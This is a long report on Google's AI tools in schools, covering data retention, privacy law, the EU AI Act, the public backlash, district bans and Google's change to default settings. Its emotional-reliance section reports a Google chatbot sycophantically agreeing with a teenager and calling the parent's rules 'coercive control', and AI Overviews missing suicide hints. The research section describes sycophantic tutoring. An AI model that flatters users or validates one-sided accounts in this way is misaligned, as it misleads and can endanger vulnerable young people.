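Administrators can find and export Gemini chats in Google Vault, a searchable archive. On 11 June, Google (2026) announced that they could now also set retention rules and legal holds, which prevent deletion, for example during a dispute. Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* explains that retention rules override the school's chat-history setting and anything the student does. A rule can last from one day to 36,500 days (about 100 years), or indefinitely.

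Temporary chats do not appear in a user's history. In June Google told schools that administrators could still reach them in Vault. According to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*, Gemini keeps them under the Vault rules only if the school uses Vault for Gemini, and otherwise does not log them. Temporary chats and chat deletion are both off by default at schools that use Vault. If a school turns them on, students see a warning that administrators might still be able to view their activity.

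Suppose a 13-year-old finishes a chat on 15 September 2026 and deletes it the next day. Gemini deletes the data if the school doesn't use Vault for Gemini. If the school has a seven-year Vault rule, the chat disappears from the student's screen, but an administrator could still read it in September 2033, when the student is 20. The seven years run from the last message, so adding to an old conversation means all of it is kept longer.

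### What Google promises, and what it leaves out

Google promises in its terms for individual Workspace services, last modified on 12 October 2026, that it "will not use Customer Data to train or fine-tune" the generative AI models behind its Workspace AI services "without Customer's prior permission or instruction". Customer data is anything the school or its users submit, store, send or receive, including essays, grades and chats. It also includes the AI's answers.

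In June, Mennuti wrote that school data is "never used to train AI models". This slightly overstates the contract, which allows training with the customer's permission. The customer is the school, not the student or parent.

The largest exception is for features that Google labels early access, alpha, beta, preview or experimental. Google may use customer data from these to "provide, test, analyze, develop and improve" them and any Google products used with them. The wording leaves it unclear whether the training promise still applies, so a school should get a written answer before it lets students join a pilot.

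Google also collects what it calls service data, such as information about a student's device, location and activity. Under its privacy notice for schools, updated in August, Google may use this data to keep the services secure and reliable and to make recommendations. It does not use personal information from the main school services for advertising.

The rules are looser for consumer products that a school can choose to allow, such as Google Search and YouTube. Google can use information from these products to develop new services. Some of the products show adverts, but Google does not personalise adverts for K-12 students. Different terms therefore apply to the same homework question depending on whether a student types it into Gemini or Google Search.

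Parents have little power to enforce any of this through the contract, which gives no rights to third parties. It also caps most damages Google would owe the school at the greater of $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees. For a school on the free edition, the cap is $1,000. Large districts may be able to negotiate better terms.

### The planned connection to other companies' software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI programs to outside information and tools. In June Google announced an MCP server for Classroom, due "in the coming months", that would let other companies' educational software use class context.

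For example, a teacher might ask another company's quiz program for practice questions on last week's fractions. The program would send a request to Google's server. If the teacher and school had allowed access, the server would return the assignment and perhaps the scores. The program's AI would then write the questions.

Outside programs can already get Classroom data through an older connection, the Classroom API. Google's *Classroom API overview* describes how developers use it for tasks such as keeping class lists in sync with a school's records system. Teachers and students can authorise these programs, but the programs are not allowed to use the data for advertising. With MCP, an AI program could more easily choose which records to request in the middle of a conversation. That would be convenient but would make it harder for a school to know in advance what a program will read.

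Once the quiz company has the data, the company's terms apply. Google's training promise would not bind the company, and deleting an assignment in Classroom would not delete the company's copy. Google would still be responsible for its own systems, but the school would have to vet the company and, where the law requires it, get parents' consent. The school should agree with the company on rules for AI training, retention and deletion before anyone turns on the connection.

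### Privacy law in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct errors, and these rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Schools usually need written consent to disclose records, but they can share them with a company that does work for the school under the school's direct control. Such a company counts as a "school official" under FERPA, and Google accepts that role in its contract.

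An AI-written report that the school keeps about a named student probably counts as an education record, so parents could ask to see it. They cannot sue under FERPA if the school refuses, but they can complain to the US Department of Education.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), schools can consent for parents if the service uses the data only for education. Google's contract relies on this, so the school gives consent when it lets children under 13 use the tools.

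The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Services now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC does not consider disclosure for AI training integral. Services also may not keep children's data indefinitely. A Vault rule that keeps a ten-year-old's chats forever is hard to reconcile with this limit, even though the school chooses the rule.

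### GDPR and European schools

In the European Union, including Poland, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the school the "controller", which decides why and how to use students' data. Google is the "processor", which handles customer data on the school's instructions. State schools usually rely on their public duty to teach as the legal basis, rather than consent, because students depend on the school and can't freely refuse. Students and parents can ask to see the data and correct mistakes.

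A school must also assess the risks in advance if its use of data is likely to create a high risk for people. AI reports on children's learning very probably meet that test. The school has to carry out this assessment itself, though Google offers a guide.

Two of the tools may store data outside Europe even if a school has chosen European storage. The Classroom app did not support that choice when it launched in June, and Google warned that usage data might be stored elsewhere until it added support later in the year. Schools' data-region settings also don't apply to Gemini Notebook, according to the privacy guide. GDPR allows transfers outside Europe under certain conditions, so neither limitation is automatically a breach, but the school's risk assessment should cover both.

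### Are the tools "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act places stricter duties on systems on its high-risk list. In education, the list includes AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. It also includes AI for admissions, for deciding what level of education someone should receive, and for detecting cheating in tests.

Tools that draft lesson plans, worksheets and rubrics almost certainly fall outside the list, because they do not evaluate anyone. Tools that draft feedback on essays are harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, and Google could argue that this covers comments a teacher checks and edits.

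Study notebooks and reports on individual students are plausibly high-risk. A diagnostic quiz that determines a student's next lessons both evaluates and steers learning. The reports in Gemini Notebook list a named student's strengths and areas to support, and Google describes the reports as a way to inform teaching.

Google's warning that these reports are "not intended for assessment or placement" helps its case, because the Act's rules depend on the provider's intended purpose. However, the exemption for preparatory work does not cover systems that profile people, and a summary of one student's strengths and weaknesses looks a lot like profiling. Regulators or courts could read the Act differently. A school that ignores the warning and uses the reports to place students in ability groups could take on some of the provider's legal duties.

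Different parts of the Act apply from different dates:

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as Gemini | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in education | Originally 2 August 2026; EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 |

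Schools planning around the last date should check it against the current text of the Act. Under the high-risk rules, providers must manage risks and design their systems for human oversight. Schools must have trained staff supervise the system and must tell students when it helps make decisions about them.

### Lawsuits, regulators and audits

The main legal disputes over Google's handling of school data began before the 2026 tools. New Mexico's attorney general sued in February 2020, alleging that Google had collected young children's data through its school products without parents' consent. Google called the claims factually wrong, and a federal judge dismissed the case that September. The state appealed, then settled this case and another children's privacy case in December 2021. Google agreed to a $3.8 million programme for children in the state.

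In April 2025, parents filed a proposed class action, *Schwarz v. Google*, in federal court in California. They alleged that Google gathered students' data through its school products and profited from it without parents' consent. The contract's ban on advertising addresses only part of that complaint, because the parents also argue that schools cannot consent for them.

European regulators have focused on how Google uses data for its own purposes. In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing students' data to Google for uses such as developing the Chrome browser, because they had no legal basis for it. After the Dutch government assessed the school package, Google said it would offer privacy commitments for service data in line with those for customer data. Its general notice for schools still treats service data and customer data differently.

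Independent auditors have certified Gemini against several security and privacy standards, and against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Google's privacy guide, last updated in May, says that Gemini Notebook does not yet have the equivalent certifications, although Google includes it among the core school services. These audits check how a company manages its systems, so they are not evidence that a report on a particular student is accurate.

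### When a report about a student is wrong

A wrong report can change what a student gets to learn. If the teacher in the invented fractions quiz accepted Gemini's grouping, the absent student with the temporary zero would get easier worksheets and less practice with hard problems. A poor score on the next hard test would then seem to confirm the first report.

Research on teachers' expectations suggests that this risk is real but usually modest. In a 1968 study, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain children, whom they had picked at random, were about to make unusual progress. Some of those children later gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, but other researchers have disputed the result ever since. Jussim and Harber reviewed the later research in 2005 and found that such effects occur but are usually small, partly because teachers' expectations are mostly accurate.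 They also found that the effects may be stronger for students from stigmatised groups.

AI reports could make the problem worse if teachers trust them more than their own first impressions, or if the same kind of error affects many classes. Google does not combine Gemini Notebook summaries across classes, which limits the damage because a wrong summary in maths will not automatically reach the history teacher.

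The legal right to correct a record helps only families who know the record exists. Teachers can catch many errors sooner by asking the student about the report. For example, a student can explain that a zero came from a missed quiz.

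## Why did students, parents and teachers say Google had gone too far?

The phrase comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of American schools, published in September 2026. It described students who had let Google's AI do their homework and then did badly in tests, and a teenager who had come to rely emotionally on a chatbot. Other critics objected that Google had given AI to children without letting schools decide. Most of these complaints concern the AI answers in Google Search or the general Gemini chatbot, and the students' stories largely predate the tools that Google released to schools from August.

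### Where the phrase came from

The article, by Shalini Ramachandran, Georgia Wells and Molly Reinmann, is listed on ponder's page *Google pushed AI into schools* under the headline "Google pushed AI into schools, and even students say it's gone too far". The technology commentator Michael Parekh quotes the headline with "Gemini AI" in place of "AI", which is a little misleading because the two students whose stories are clearest used Google Search.

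Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: The Missing 'Tough Love' in AI for Kids* that the reporters interviewed more than 60 teachers, school officials, parents, children and clinicians, and read more than a dozen Google research papers.

On 2 October, the Polish technology site Spider's Web published a summary by Maciej Gajewski titled *Google wpuścił Gemini do szkół. Nawet uczniowie mówią, że przesadził* (2026), which means "Google let Gemini into schools. Even students say it went too far." The article credits the Journal and places the dispute in American schools, although the headline alone could suggest that the complaints came from Polish students.

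Later Polish coverage was also about the United States. In November, PC Format's *„Hej Google, niezła próba. Nie chcemy twojego Gemini”* (2026) reported that Chicago's public schools would rather change search engines than accept Google's AI. Neither article shows what Polish teachers or students think of the new tools. Polish school accounts did not have study notebooks on 2 October, because Google had left the European Economic Area out of the September release.

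The Markup used the phrase before the Journal did. In November 2025 it asked in a headline whether a Google AI tool had gone too far, after an English teacher in Los Angeles noticed a sudden change in students' work. That article was mainly about Google Lens.

### Good homework marks and failed tests

An eighth grader in Pennsylvania interviewed by the Journal first typed algebra problems into Google Search to finish his homework faster. According to Spider's Web, he then used AI for other subjects, including to write essays and describe the parts of a volcano. He got mostly B's during the year but failed the algebra final. He told the reporters that AI had slowed his thinking and that he struggled to work out answers on tests without it.

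A 15-year-old in Virginia regularly used AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, on a school computer. Her grades in geography and algebra fell sharply, to C's by Parekh's account. They improved after she stopped relying on AI.

Both stories fit the Turkish trial, in which students with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but then scored lower on the test. The Virginia student's story is slightly stronger evidence than the Pennsylvania student's because her grades recovered. But a student who gives up AI may also start studying harder, and a final exam can go badly for many reasons. The stories show how AI answers can hide a problem from a teacher for months, but not how often that happens.

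The Journal also pointed to test results in cities. The share of New York City students in grades three to eight who were proficient in reading fell by 6 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Scores in English, science and maths fell in Boston and Denver, which had both promoted Gemini to teenagers. Parekh notes that the districts warned against blaming any one tool.

### Gemini in Miami's high schools

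Miami-Dade County Public Schools, the third-largest school district in the United States, blocked AI chatbots in 2023. Two years later it began giving Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), a republished New York Times article, called this the largest American project of its kind.

Before the district chose Gemini, its technology staff spent months comparing nearly a dozen AI tools. Some posed as teenage hackers to try to provoke racist, violent or sexual replies. The staff preferred Gemini partly because Google promised not to train its models on what students typed.

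Daniel Mateo, the assistant superintendent who designed the project, then demonstrated the chatbot to nearly 400 principals. When he asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, Gemini offered to help structure one instead. This may have reassured the principals more than it should have. In January 2026, Common Sense Media reported in *Gemini K-12* that the schools' version would complete essays and homework.

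Some Miami teachers liked how the first lessons went. Tracy Lowd, who teaches social studies, had 11th graders ask Gemini to answer as President Kennedy and then compare its replies with speeches they had already studied. The students found the imitation awkward but credible. The exercise didn't depend on the replies being accurate, because the students' task was to judge them.

Maria Chirino, an English teacher, had expected students to let the chatbot write their paragraphs, but found that they liked getting immediate comments and could revise without waiting a day or two. One 10th grader pasted in a paragraph on free will along with Chirino's marking criteria. Gemini gave it full marks and found no major errors. The paragraph may have deserved full marks, but a student who gets them has little reason to revise. Chirino still graded the work and planned to check the chatbot's assessments.

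The Journal interviewed an art history teacher in Miami. Her A and B students in an Advanced Placement course, a college-level course for high schools, failed the exam and told her they had used AI all year. Parekh's summary does not name the tool, so the students could have used Gemini, ChatGPT or both.

These accounts are consistent. Lowd and Chirino described single exercises that they had planned and supervised, while the art history students described a year of use that their teacher seems to have learned about only after the exam. The district employed 17,000 teachers when it introduced the chatbot and had trained just over 1,000 educators, so most students probably had at least some teachers who had not been trained to spot or prevent that kind of use.

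### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

The Journal's most troubling story is about a high school junior in Maryland who complained to a Google chatbot about limits on screen time. According to transcripts the reporters read, the chatbot began one reply with "You are absolutely right" and described the mother's rules as "coercive control", a term for a pattern of domination in an abusive relationship.

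Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote about the subject to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 21 October. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, reports that they asked nine questions and wanted answers by 2 November. 吳 (2026), in *美國參議員質疑 Google 校園 AI 恐影響學童身心發展*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that the senators mentioned a Maryland teenager who was hospitalised after relying too heavily on Google's AI. This is probably the same student.

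Nobody can tell from a news report how much the chatbot contributed to that student's illness. The transcript is still worrying, because the chatbot treated a parent's rules as abuse when it had only a teenager's account of an argument at home.

Google replied that it designs Gemini not to act like a companion, imitate intimacy or express needs of its own. It also trains Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. A user in crisis sees a one-click link to professional help, and Google's charitable arm has promised $30 million over three years to support crisis lines around the world. Google added that Gemini is no substitute for clinical care.

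The Maryland transcript is hard to reconcile with that description, unless it predates some of the safeguards. Common Sense Media also rated the schools' version of Gemini "High" risk overall in January. Its reviewers praised the privacy protections but objected that administrators could not turn off mental health support.

The organisation gave AI Overviews and AI Mode a worse rating, "Unacceptable". Testers used accounts for children aged 11 and 15, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. According to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, AI Overviews missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones. When one tester hinted at dying and asked how their mother could get into their email, AI Overviews missed the hint and explained how to arrange access.

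Parekh notes that Google disputes some of the outside testing. Even if the true rates were much lower, a search summary is a poor place to handle such messages, because a teacher or counsellor would not normally see the search.

### What Google's researchers had warned

Google's own researchers had already described many of these risks in public. In May 2024, more than 70 of them published *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, about an early version of LearnLM. The paper, which Parekh quotes, argues that training a model to be "helpful" can work against learning because students get the answer and skip the practice, which gives them "an illusion of mastery before it has been achieved".

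The paper also discussed sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. A sycophantic tutor might accept 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 because the student sounds sure of it. When the researchers trained their model to resist this, it became better at spotting mistakes and slightly worse at celebrating success.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 273-page Google report from the same year, covered more than schools. In the passages Parekh quotes, it warned that children who use chatty, human-like assistants might engage less with ideas and feel less capable.

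Parekh concludes that the researchers saw the danger and Google released the products anyway, which is partly fair. The 2024 papers predicted risks but did not measure harm in classrooms, and the first also described an attempt to build something better. Guided Learning came out of the same research. But Google opened the Gemini app to students of all ages in June 2025, before Guided Learning existed, and then left the mode optional. It did not announce a coaching version of Search until November 2026, two and a half years after its researchers had explained why instant answers are bad for students.

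Two researchers criticised Google in the Journal. Mikel Rodriguez, a former research scientist at the company, called AI in schools "an experiment on an entire generation on cognitive development, with no control group". Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab, now a visiting researcher at Google, said that "we learned nothing from social media".

Google told the paper that its studies show AI helps students learn when teachers lead the lesson. The trial in Sierra Leone, which did have a control group, supports this. But it tested Guided Learning in planned lessons, so it does not address Rodriguez's point about students who use AI Overviews alone at home.

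### Do the complaints apply to the new tools?

Few of the complaints involve assignments that required students to use AI. In one that does, a Brooklyn sixth grader had to get feedback from Gemini on a science experiment, according to AInauten's *AI in the classroom prompts tide of concern*. The student's mother, Kelly Clancy, later founded a campaign group, Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces.

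| Complaint | Product | Relevance to the new school tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania student failed algebra final | AI answers in Google Search | Indirect: students can still search for answers while using the new tools |
| Virginia student's grades fell | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Miami art history students failed exam | Not identified | Unclear |
| Chatbot took a Maryland student's side against a parent | A Google chatbot, probably the Gemini app | A student could confide in any tool with an open chat |
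| Los Angeles teacher saw a sudden change in students' work | Google Lens, according to the article's subheading | Indirect: Lens is another source of answers |
| Brooklyn student had to ask Gemini for feedback | Gemini chatbot, used for classwork | Closest to a teacher-led activity |

The dates also limit what readers can conclude from the complaints. The Pennsylvania student's final came at the end of a school year, and Google opened the Gemini tab in Classroom to students under 18 only in August 2026. Teachers could not assign Guided Learning there until November. None of the stories is about a teacher using Gemini to draft a worksheet or find out which students are falling behind.

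If anything, the complaints about learning favor Guided Learning over a search summary, provided that the coaching works and students keep using it. They also give reason to doubt that a good new tool will be enough on its own. The Pennsylvania student needed only a search box to avoid his algebra, and a teacher who reads every Guided Learning transcript still won't see what students look up in another tab.

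The Maryland story applies more widely. A student who opens Guided Learning for help with an essay about family can easily start describing their own family. If the teacher assigned the activity, they can read the conversation, which offers some protection, but the report Google sends them covers learning and may not flag a worrying remark. Schools should decide who will read these conversations, and how soon, before assigning the activity.

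### Teachers who support the tools, and their links to Google

Favourable accounts come from independent teachers as well as from Google. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes an August lesson on how to word prompts to get useful, accurate answers. Simon Sharick, who teaches social studies in Plymouth, Ohio, supervised the students as they used Gemini for the first time. Many teenagers already use chatbots outside school, and Jorge Bulnes, the principal of the Miami school where Lowd and Chirino teach, told the Times that schools have "an obligation to help them navigate that usage".

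This argument is reasonable, but it supports teaching students about AI more than using any particular product. A class could learn to check a chatbot's claims about Kennedy from a printed transcript, without student accounts.

Google has closer links to some of the other supporters:

| Supporter | View | Link to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Valle | Gemini acts like a personal tutor and helps students who are learning English | Google employee responsible for Florida's schools |
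| Jose Dotres, Miami-Dade superintendent | Every student should have the tools to succeed, whatever their zip code | The district is a Google partner and gets free test preparation and teacher training |
| Richard Culatta, head of ISTE+ASCD | Teachers need training because they feel unprepared for AI | Google pays for AI training that the organisation provides |
| Joseph South, chief innovation officer of ISTE+ASCD | Schools cannot ignore or ban AI | The same funding |

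Valle (2025) was writing on Google's own blog, in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*. Dotres was speaking about free SAT practice papers in a February press release from Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026).

Google's *Partnering to power Miami's AI-ready future* promises an AI course for all 18,000 of the district's teachers, as well as sessions and certificates from its Gemini Academy. Teachers who volunteer for a company's training are likely to be keener on its tools than their colleagues are, so their praise is a poor guide to what teachers as a whole think. A certificate doesn't make their opinions dishonest, though, and teachers who have spent hours with a tool may know its faults better than a critic does.

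ISTE+ASCD, the association that hosted the June conference, has much wider reach. Peter Greene, a retired English teacher, attacked its training deal with Google in *Google's AI Push For Schools*, a post on the blog Curmudgucation. In another post, he mocked the claim on a training slide that AI would make a teacher a "learning conductor". He argued that good instruction requires a human, and that Gemini can only imitate lessons it has absorbed.

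That criticism goes too far when applied to lesson planning, since the English trial with ChatGPT found no noticeable loss of quality. Greene's argument about the funding is stronger. When a teachers' association takes a company's money to train its members, schools need advice from someone else on whether to use the company's product.

Google's critics have interests too. Common Sense Media, whose ratings strongly influenced the debate, announced a partnership with Google's competitor OpenAI in 2024. But others can repeat the tests behind Common Sense Media's findings on Gemini and Search, so readers can check them without trusting the organisation.

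### Who should decide?

Some critics objected mainly that Google had made decisions that belonged to schools. In August, Google turned the Gemini chatbot on by default for many school accounts. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, argued in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that this put the burden on administrators to notice the change and reverse it.

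Schools had even less choice over Search. Google replied to the senators' letter that teachers and administrators decide how to use its technology. This was largely true of the tools in Classroom, because administrators can switch them off, but administrators could not remove AI Overviews and AI Mode from Search. In July, Education Week (2026) reported that Common Sense Media had advised elementary schools to bar students from Google Search altogether.

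Amanda Bickerstaff, of the training organisation AI for Education, said in an article on The Next Web that this would be unrealistic: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" But David Monahan of Fairplay, a child safety group, thought schools should stop using Google's products if the company would not disable AI for students.

Mir (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued more narrowly in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* that schools should have clear controls that stay as schools set them. A school could accept this argument whether it likes Guided Learning or wants no AI at all. InternetUA's *Google обмежить доступ школярів до Gemini та ШІ-функцій у пошуку* (2026) reports that Rohit Chopra, a California official and former federal trade commissioner, also objected to technology companies pressuring schools and experimenting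 on children.

Parents' campaigns have demanded more than better settings. Clancy's group wants New York City to suspend AI in its public schools for two years. According to AInauten, more than 1,100 parents in Bend, Oregon, have petitioned to keep generative AI off students' devices. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI products for students from preschool through high school. Such a pause would stop Guided Learning and study notebooks as well as ordinary Gemini, but teachers could still use AI to plan lessons.

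It is hard to know how many people share these views, because the Journal's reporters chose whom to interview and a petition counts only those who sign it. Google's figure of more than 170 million students and teachers served worldwide doesn't measure support either, because it includes people who use only email or documents. A useful poll would draw a representative sample and ask about each product separately, since a parent might want AI Overviews gone, tolerate Guided Learning and be glad that a teacher spends less time writing worksheets.

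On 11 November students, teachers and parents gathered across the street from Google's Chicago office to oppose its rules on AI in Search. On 1 December parents from eight states sued the company, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). They want a court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. Such an order could remove the teachers' tools as well as the students' chatbot.

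## How did school systems respond, and what did Google change?

In August 2026 Google gave schools six days' notice that it was opening the Gemini tab in Classroom to children. Within a month the two largest American school districts had restricted students' use of AI. In November Google announced that four of its products would be off for K-12 students until a school turned them on. One of the four is Google Search, which Google will not offer schools without its AI answers. By early December, the Los Angeles school district had itself removed the AI summaries from students' search results, and Chicago's district was about to try.

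### What Google switched on in August

Google announced the change on 4 August and began it on 10 August. The New York Times reported it on 14 August, and Torney notes that several administrators told the newspaper they had found out only afterwards.

Press accounts often described this as Google turning on its chatbot for children. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote that until August schools could turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or over. That was true of the tab in Classroom, but schools had been able to open the Gemini app itself to students of all ages since June 2025. What children gained in August depended on what their school had already chosen:

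| School's settings before 10 August | What students under 18 gained |
|---|---|
| Gemini app and Gemini Notebook both off for students | Nothing |
| Either one on, and the tab's own setting never changed | The Gemini tab in Classroom |
| Either one on, but the tab turned off for students | Nothing |

The middle row shows why administrators were surprised. Before August, the tab was on by default only for teachers and adult students, so children at a middle school that left the setting alone would not see it. From 10 August, 11-year-olds at the same school would see the tab even though the school had not changed the setting. The school had agreed to the chatbot or to Gemini Notebook at some point, but nobody had asked it about adding AI to Classroom.

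Jiang's headline in Education Week on 1 September described schools as "caught flat-footed". A district could have refused the tab quickly if someone there had read Google's post. But it had less than a week to arrange for its lawyers and a few teachers to review the tab first, just as many schools were preparing for a new year.

Google had planned something broader a year earlier. LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a notice from a technology service for schools in New York State, warned that Google would turn on Gemini and NotebookLM for existing customers that did not opt out by 1 August 2025. According to Torney, Google did not carry out this plan. Google's public page *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* said that features like Gemini were off for teenagers until administrators turned them on. Administrators who remembered that assurance had some reason to expect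 that new student features would also stay off until they turned them on.

Torney also objected to another setting Google was adding to all accounts, including those of students under 18. It uses saved activity and location data to personalise recommendations unless someone opts out.

### New York and Los Angeles restrict AI

On 2 September, New York City's public schools blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students, from pre-kindergarten to 8th grade. High school students may use it only for specific purposes, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Hours later, Los Angeles banned students from using AI on school devices for the 2026-27 school year.

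Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that the Los Angeles ban applies to every grade, though some early reports described both bans as covering only elementary and middle schools. Both districts said they would use the year to write AI policies.

The August change was only part of the background to the bans. Los Angeles had already cracked down on screen time, and the bans cover generative AI from any company, including tools that few people had complained about. A seventh grader in Brooklyn cannot do a Guided Learning assignment this year, even with a teacher reading the transcript. The teacher can presumably still use Gemini to plan the lesson, because the Associated Press describes the bans as limits on students.

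Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools who now runs an education programme at the Aspen Institute, told Axios that this kind of technology benefits students with special needs and those learning English. "We shouldn't throw that out," she said. She also thought it was too early to judge any district's policy.

Teachers' doubts help explain why a pause appealed to districts. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cites, 55% said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said AI makes it harder to gauge what students know. These are impressions, and teachers may notice cheating more readily than sensible use. But more than half also said their school had given them no guidance on AI, which they are well placed to know. A year's pause would help with that if the district spends it writing guidance and training people to follow it.

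Education Next's *AI is Officially Here, There, Everywhere, and Nowhere* reports that several big-city districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its launch in November 2022, and that most had changed course within months. In Walla Walla, Washington, the district's technology director said he was "a little bit red-faced" about having blocked it. The 2026 restrictions may last longer than those bans because the districts have set a period for them and a task to complete in that time. They are also harder to enforce because AI answers now appear in the search engine that students use for ordinary research, whereas in 2022 a district could block one website.

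### Districts that kept or widened access

Utah's state school board, by contrast, adopted Gemini for Education. Google will train Utah teachers who opt in, and students and teachers will get free AI courses and career certificates through December 2027, according to Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*. The board said it wanted to give districts the resources to handle AI safely. According to the announcement, schools keep control of their data and conversations do not train AI models.

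Miami-Dade, which began giving Gemini to its high school students in 2025, cites different reasons. According to Google, the chatbot gives students who are learning English instant translations and definitions, and contributes to more equitable learning. Teenagers whose parents can't help with English homework or pay for a tutor could benefit a good deal.

Henry County, a Kentucky school district, turned to Gemini to save teachers time. *How a Kentucky school district is scaling writing feedback with Gemini* (Masters, 2026) describes how the district gave Gemini official testing materials and state standards so that it could help with feedback on writing. Masters, the district's superintendent, considers the method cost-effective and says it has saved thousands of hours.

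Google published the Miami and Kentucky stories, and none of the three accounts includes a trial of what students learned. They do show that a district can have reasonable grounds for adopting these tools. Henry County's project also differs from the disputed defaults, because the district chose a task and gave the AI the standards to work from. A parent could support that project and still object to a chatbot that appears in a child's account without anyone at the school choosing it.

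### The November change, step by step

On 3 November Google announced the opposite default for students. It said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, quotes the main passages of the post by Phillips, Google's vice president for education. The change will work like this:

1. Google will turn off the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search for K-12 student accounts. It expects to do so in early 2027, and has promised schools more details beforehand.
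2. An administrator will then have to turn on each product that the school wants. The four have separate controls, so a school could choose Gemini Notebook and leave the Gemini app off.
3. Anything the administrator does not turn on will stay off. Students who try to use Google Search at a school that has left it off will see a message that it isn't available.

Google's wording, "entirely off" until administrators "explicitly turn them on", suggests that schools already using Gemini will have to turn it on again. Teachers with Guided Learning assignments due the week of the change would want to know its date. The Classroom tab also currently requires either Gemini or Gemini Notebook, so a school that wants the tab may have to turn on two products.

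Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, described the plan as an "on/off" switch for AI. The choice is hard because the switch for Search controls the ordinary list of links and the AI features together.

On 8 November, *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the New York local news site FingerLakes1, reported that Google had clarified that a school can disable the Gemini chatbot and keep Search. The AI features inside Search remain. Many headlines summarized the policy as "reject AI and lose Search", which is too broad. The table shows how the policy affects different schools.

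| What a school wants for its students | Do Google's planned controls allow it? |
|---|---|
| Gemini and Search | Yes, by turning on both |
| Search with its AI answers, but no Gemini chatbot | Yes |
| Gemini Notebook, but no Search | Yes, because each has its own control |
| Search without AI Overviews | No |
| No Google AI of any kind | Yes, but students lose Google Search |

Confusion about the policy continued after the clarification. In a caption about the 11 November protest outside Google's Chicago office, Education Week still described the policy as not allowing Search without "features like AI Overview and Gemini".

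The fourth row matters most to New York and Los Angeles, because a district that has banned generative AI for children cannot turn on Search as Google offers it without breaking its own rule. Google's pilot of Guided Learning in Search would not solve this, since a coaching chatbot is also generative AI.

### Why Google won't separate Search from AI

Google says it can't shut off AI Overviews in the school version of its search engine. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," Phillips told the New York Times, in a quotation that Ortutay and colleagues repeated. *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) also reported that Google would not shut them off.

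Whether that is convincing depends on what "AI" means. The districts want Google to stop putting generated answers above the links. They aren't asking it to remove the machine learning that search engines have long used to rank pages, which would probably make Search much worse. Los Angeles has already found a way to remove the generated answers and keep the links on its own devices. Google presumably could too, so its refusal looks more like a product decision than a technical limit.

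In November, hundreds of Google employees signed a petition against the decision, asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep the rest of Search. They complained that the policy, as the press had reported it, made Google look as if it was "punishing schools for not using AI".

Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote that Google was "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among those who accused the company of pressuring schools, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). Carrillo's NPR report, *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), described parents and educators as frustrated and wondering about Google's motives.

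Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer for Los Angeles schools, told a school board committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." If schools can replace Search that easily, Google's threat to withdraw it puts less pressure on them, and the charge of coercion is weaker. Schools would find it much harder to replace their Chromebooks or the assignments stored in Classroom, but Google has not threatened to withdraw those. Still, a district that depends on Google for so much else may hesitate to fight it publicly over one product.

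### Los Angeles, Fairfax and Chicago

Some districts looked for a way to remove the AI summaries from students' Google searches while keeping the links. Fairfax County in Virginia developed a browser plug-in that does this.

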